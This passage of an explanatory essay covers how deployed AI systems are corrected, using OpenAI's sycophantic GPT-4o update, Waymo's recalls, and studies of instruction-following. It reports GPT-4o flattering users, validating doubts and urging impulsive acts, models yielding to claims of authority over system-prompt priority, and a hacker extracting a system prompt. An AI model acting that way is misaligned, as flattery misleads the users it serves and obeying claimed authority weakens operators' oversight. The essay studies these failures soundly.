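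The case histories contain more serious examples. If researchers had discovered that tetracycline did not damage children's teeth, nothing in Mycin would have identified the rule that depended on the belief that it did. Whoever changed amiodarone's code at the Boston hospital evidently had no warning that an alert depended on it.

A program without such records can still look for contradictions and change as few beliefs as possible. This doesn't help when the clerk only withdraws Ana's old job, because the belief that she is on Lisbon time contradicts nothing. If the clerk then enters that she works in Denver, the program can detect a conflict with Lisbon time, but consistency alone doesn't determine which statement to give up, since rejecting Denver would also remove the conflict.

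An engineer can add a missing reason to a knowledge base in one line, if somebody still knows it, and the program will then use it every time. Recovering such reasons can be slow, as Clancey found with Mycin. But a language model that has already learned from billions of sentences may contain no separate reason that an engineer could recover, because many sentences will have contributed a little to the same belief.

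## Observation of how AI systems in public use are corrected

The operators of a large language model usually can't find and delete a mistaken belief in the model. When a system in public use has gone wrong, its operators have instead returned to an earlier version, retrained it, or put explicit limits around it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Waymo's driverless taxis are two of the better-documented cases, because OpenAI published an account of its mistake and American regulators require Waymo to report safety defects.

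### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, some of them meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback probably amplified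 the shift, since it can favour agreeable answers.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Some invented scores show how that can happen. Suppose a company adds two new reward signals that both favour agreement:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Each new signal | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If one new signal gets a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the flattering one scores 0.58, so training still favours honesty. The company gets the same result if it tests the other new signal alone. With both in place, the main signal has only three-fifths of the weight. The honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours flattery.

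OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it, but none of the tests measured flattery. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before each conversation. The change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

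Restoring the old version also discarded whatever the update had improved. OpenAI doesn't explain why it withdrew the whole update, but its account suggests that it couldn't remove one part because training had mixed the effects of all the changes into one set of weights. OpenAI could have retrained the model without the new signal, but retraining and testing would have taken time, and it wasn't yet sure which changes were to blame. The direct edits to weights that researchers had tried in laboratories mostly change single facts, not general tendencies such as agreeing with people.

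OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI uses the Model Spec as one of its standards when it designs reward signals. But in this case the document was closer to Brachman and Levesque's manual in a drawer, because it didn't control the model's behaviour in the way they require of a knowledge base.

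### Waymo and the stopped school bus

In Texas, a driver approaching a school bus that has stopped and is displaying its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. This rule is simpler than anything in the Model Spec, but in autumn 2025 Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly broke it by stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving past them.

Waymo described one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Its engineers had designed the cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to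 clear the way. The fault resembles those XCON's engineers faced, because changing one part of the system made an unchanged part malfunction.

Waymo dates the first event of this kind to 22 September. It decided on a fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company then said it believed its cars were better than human drivers around school buses.

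This fault probably doesn't explain all the violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that Austin's school district had videos of violations from as early as the first week of classes in August. But Waymo did not deploy the August software widely until mid-September. Violations also continued after the fix. The district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News.

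One of these cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a question to a human remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

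In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had been adequate. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Nobody outside Waymo can say how many updates the problem has needed. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, counted at least two failed attempts at a fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, so a later change may have worked.

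Learning alone doesn't explain this delay. Waymo's cars combine learned parts with parts that engineers designed, and the recalled fault arose from the way a designed priority interacted with a new prediction method. Waymo doesn't say whether that method changed through retraining, new code or both. In the January case, a person made the immediate mistake. The history shows that a rule anyone can state in one sentence may be hard to build into a system that has to recognise the situation, predict what others will do and weigh the rule against other priorities.

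### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo has sometimes dealt with a fault by keeping its cars away from the places where it occurs. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo changed its maps and weather limits the same day so that its cars would avoid roads at high risk of flooding. When Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

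Road works on freeways have been harder to deal with. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers two groups of incidents. In April, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and into construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars may not have recognised the construction zone or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software in June, and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

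The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Another car drove on the shoulder to try to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show that it had corrected the fault. A spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every city where it had offered them.

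Later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice, once for a fault involving closed lanes and once because cars had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already fixed the second fault.

| Fault | Immediate limit | Software fix | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | None | November 2025 | NHTSA is investigating whether the fix was adequate |
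| Entering flooded roads | Maps and weather limits, same day | In development in May 2026 | Not reported |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving | June 2026 | Fault returned, no new fix yet |
| Moving off despite police hand signals | None reported | Before the recall | Fixed, according to Waymo |

The immediate limits are explicit statements about where and when a car may drive. Like OpenAI's change to the system prompt, they took effect much faster than a repair to the system itself. They are also crude, because keeping a car off the freeway does not teach it to recognise a closed lane. They also work only if the operator is willing to use them. Austin's school district asked Waymo not to drive when children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused.

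### Who counts the incidents

These cases show that certain kinds of failure happen, but they are little evidence of how often. NHTSA began its first school bus investigation after a media report of a single incident in Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been others. Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing cars, but the same behaviour might go unrecorded in a city whose buses have none.

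The companies also control much of the evidence. NHTSA's summary of the November inquiry marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but OpenAI wrote it after users had noticed the flattery, and admits that it said too little about the changes in its original release notes. Companies may never have publicly explained updates that went wrong less visibly.

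There is also no comparison group. No fleet of taxis with hand-written programs has driven the same streets as Waymo's, so nobody can say whether engineers would have fixed such a fleet faster. Readable rules can also stay broken for a long time, as the hospital alerts did. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, who are the fairest comparison available. Even a system that is much safer than people overall can have a fault that takes more than a year to correct.

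### Keeping knowledge in text outside the weights

OpenAI could change GPT-4o's behaviour on a Sunday night because part of what guided the model was text. Operators now keep a good deal of knowledge in this form, in four main ways:

- Standing instructions, such as a system prompt, which the model receives every time.
- Retrieved documents, which a search program finds for each question and places in front of it.
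- Memory files, in which a program saves notes from earlier conversations.
- Skill files, which describe how to do one kind of task. The model first sees only a short description and opens the full file when a task calls for it.

In each case, a person can read and edit the text without changing the model's weights. If a company keeps its staff directory in a document and Ana moves from Lisbon to Denver, a clerk changes one line. When someone next asks about her, the search program finds the new line, and the model can also infer her new time zone because it has learned which one Denver is in. Cohen and colleagues found the same advantage when they put new facts in the prompt instead of editing the weights.

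People can also compare two versions of a text. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hacker, claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt before and after OpenAI's change. In the version he published, an instruction to be direct and avoid flattery had replaced one to match the user's tone. A reader can understand that difference in a few seconds, whereas the difference between the two models' weights would be a list of billions of numbers.

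The text must be readable, but it must also cause the behaviour. In Prolog, the inference engine guarantees that it does. Here the engine is a neural network, which may not follow the text because it has also learned information and patterns of behaviour from training.

### How reliably models follow the text

In *ClashEval*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou (2024) gave six language models documents containing deliberate errors, for instance about drug doses. Even when a model's own answer was right, it adopted the document's error more than 60% of the time. Models were less likely to adopt an error the further it was from the truth and the more confident they were in their own answer. This tendency protects users from absurd mistakes in documents, but it also makes models harder to correct, because a true correction that contradicts a confident answer may look just like an absurd mistake.

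*What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports that models told to rely only on the text they were given could not fully suppress what they had already learned. The models relied more on new information when it was explained. Anyone who maintains such documents therefore has a practical reason to record why a fact has changed as well as the fact itself. Mycin's developers had failed to record such reasons for human readers.

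Instructions can also conflict, and operators usually assume that a system prompt takes priority over what a user types. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models with simple formatting conflicts, such as one instruction to write in capitals and another to write in lower case. The models did not reliably follow the instruction with the higher priority. They were strongly biased towards certain kinds of instruction, whatever the source, and claims of authority or expertise influenced them more than the official ranking did. So a model may not follow the order of priority that an engineer reads in the text.

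Models are also less likely to follow every instruction in a long text. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. Given all 500, the best model included 68%, and models tended to favour the earlier instructions. Newer models probably do better, but even a small failure rate matters when there are many instructions. If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time, independently of the rest, it will follow a full list of 20 about 82% of the time and a full list of 100 about 37% of the time.

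AI agents can also follow written instructions without benefiting from them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) studied the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. The agents generally followed the files, which raised the cost of the work by more than 20% without making them reliably better at finishing it. The paper recommends including only what is strictly necessary. In *SkillsBench* (2026), by contrast, skill files that people had prepared carefully raised the share of tasks that agents completed by about 16 percentage points, although agents did worse on some tasks. Skill files that the models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average.

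Text outside the weights helps more with correction than with the other four tasks that make up manageability. An engineer can change one line, see at once what has changed, and undo it. The text is also easy to inspect, but what the model learned in training is not, and that training still determines the model's behaviour in every case the text doesn't cover.

Written instructions make a model's answers somewhat easier to explain. An engineer who finds a relevant line can delete it, ask the question again several times and see whether the answer changes, all without access to the weights. Finding the line does not by itself prove that it caused the answer. The model's behaviour is also easier to predict than it would be without the instructions, though much harder to predict than that of a program that must obey them. It is hardly any easier to verify, since nobody can show that the model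 will follow the instructions in every case.

Editable text can also do harm. OpenAI found that in some cases a user's saved memories made the flattery worse. Users can read and delete these memories, but it may not be obvious which to remove, since each may be true and harmless by itself.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

A recent mathematical proof has the opposite combination of properties, since a computer can verify it completely but almost nobody can read it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer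 checks every step.

A Lean proof starts from axioms and definitions, and each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program, the kernel, rejects any step that doesn't. Checking a proof is therefore routine, however hard it was to find. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified this proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. A person still has to check that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that its definitions mean what they should, but that requires reading only a tiny part of the text.

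By the usual description, this proof is as explicit as a system can be. Every statement is written in symbols with an exact meaning, and Lean can trace any of them back to the axioms. The proof is also easier to correct than most knowledge bases in one respect, because if someone changes a definition, Lean identifies the later steps that no longer follow, much as Doyle's program found the conclusions that had lost their support.

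At five seconds a line, a person would need about 23,600 hours to read the proof, or roughly 12 years of full-time work. They would then know that each step was valid, but might still not know why the hypothesis is true. The proof is hard to understand only because it is so long, whereas the network that helped to find it is opaque because its parts have no agreed meaning.

Ten weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had explained why this matters to them in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving famous problems was only ever a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. On that view, a proof nobody can follow settles whether the hypothesis is true but leaves out much of what mathematicians wanted from it, such as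 ideas they could use elsewhere. Michie's ultra-strong criterion is a similar requirement for learning programs.

A second version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The new one is about 220 times shorter, and at the same speed a person could read it in under three weeks of full-time work. It may not be much clearer, since short definitions can be hard to understand, as "ancestor" was for the students who struggled with it. But mathematicians can keep rewriting the proof for human readers and use Lean to check whether each version still proves the same theorem. By contrast, someone who replaces a large neural network with a simpler model can usually only measure how often the two agree.
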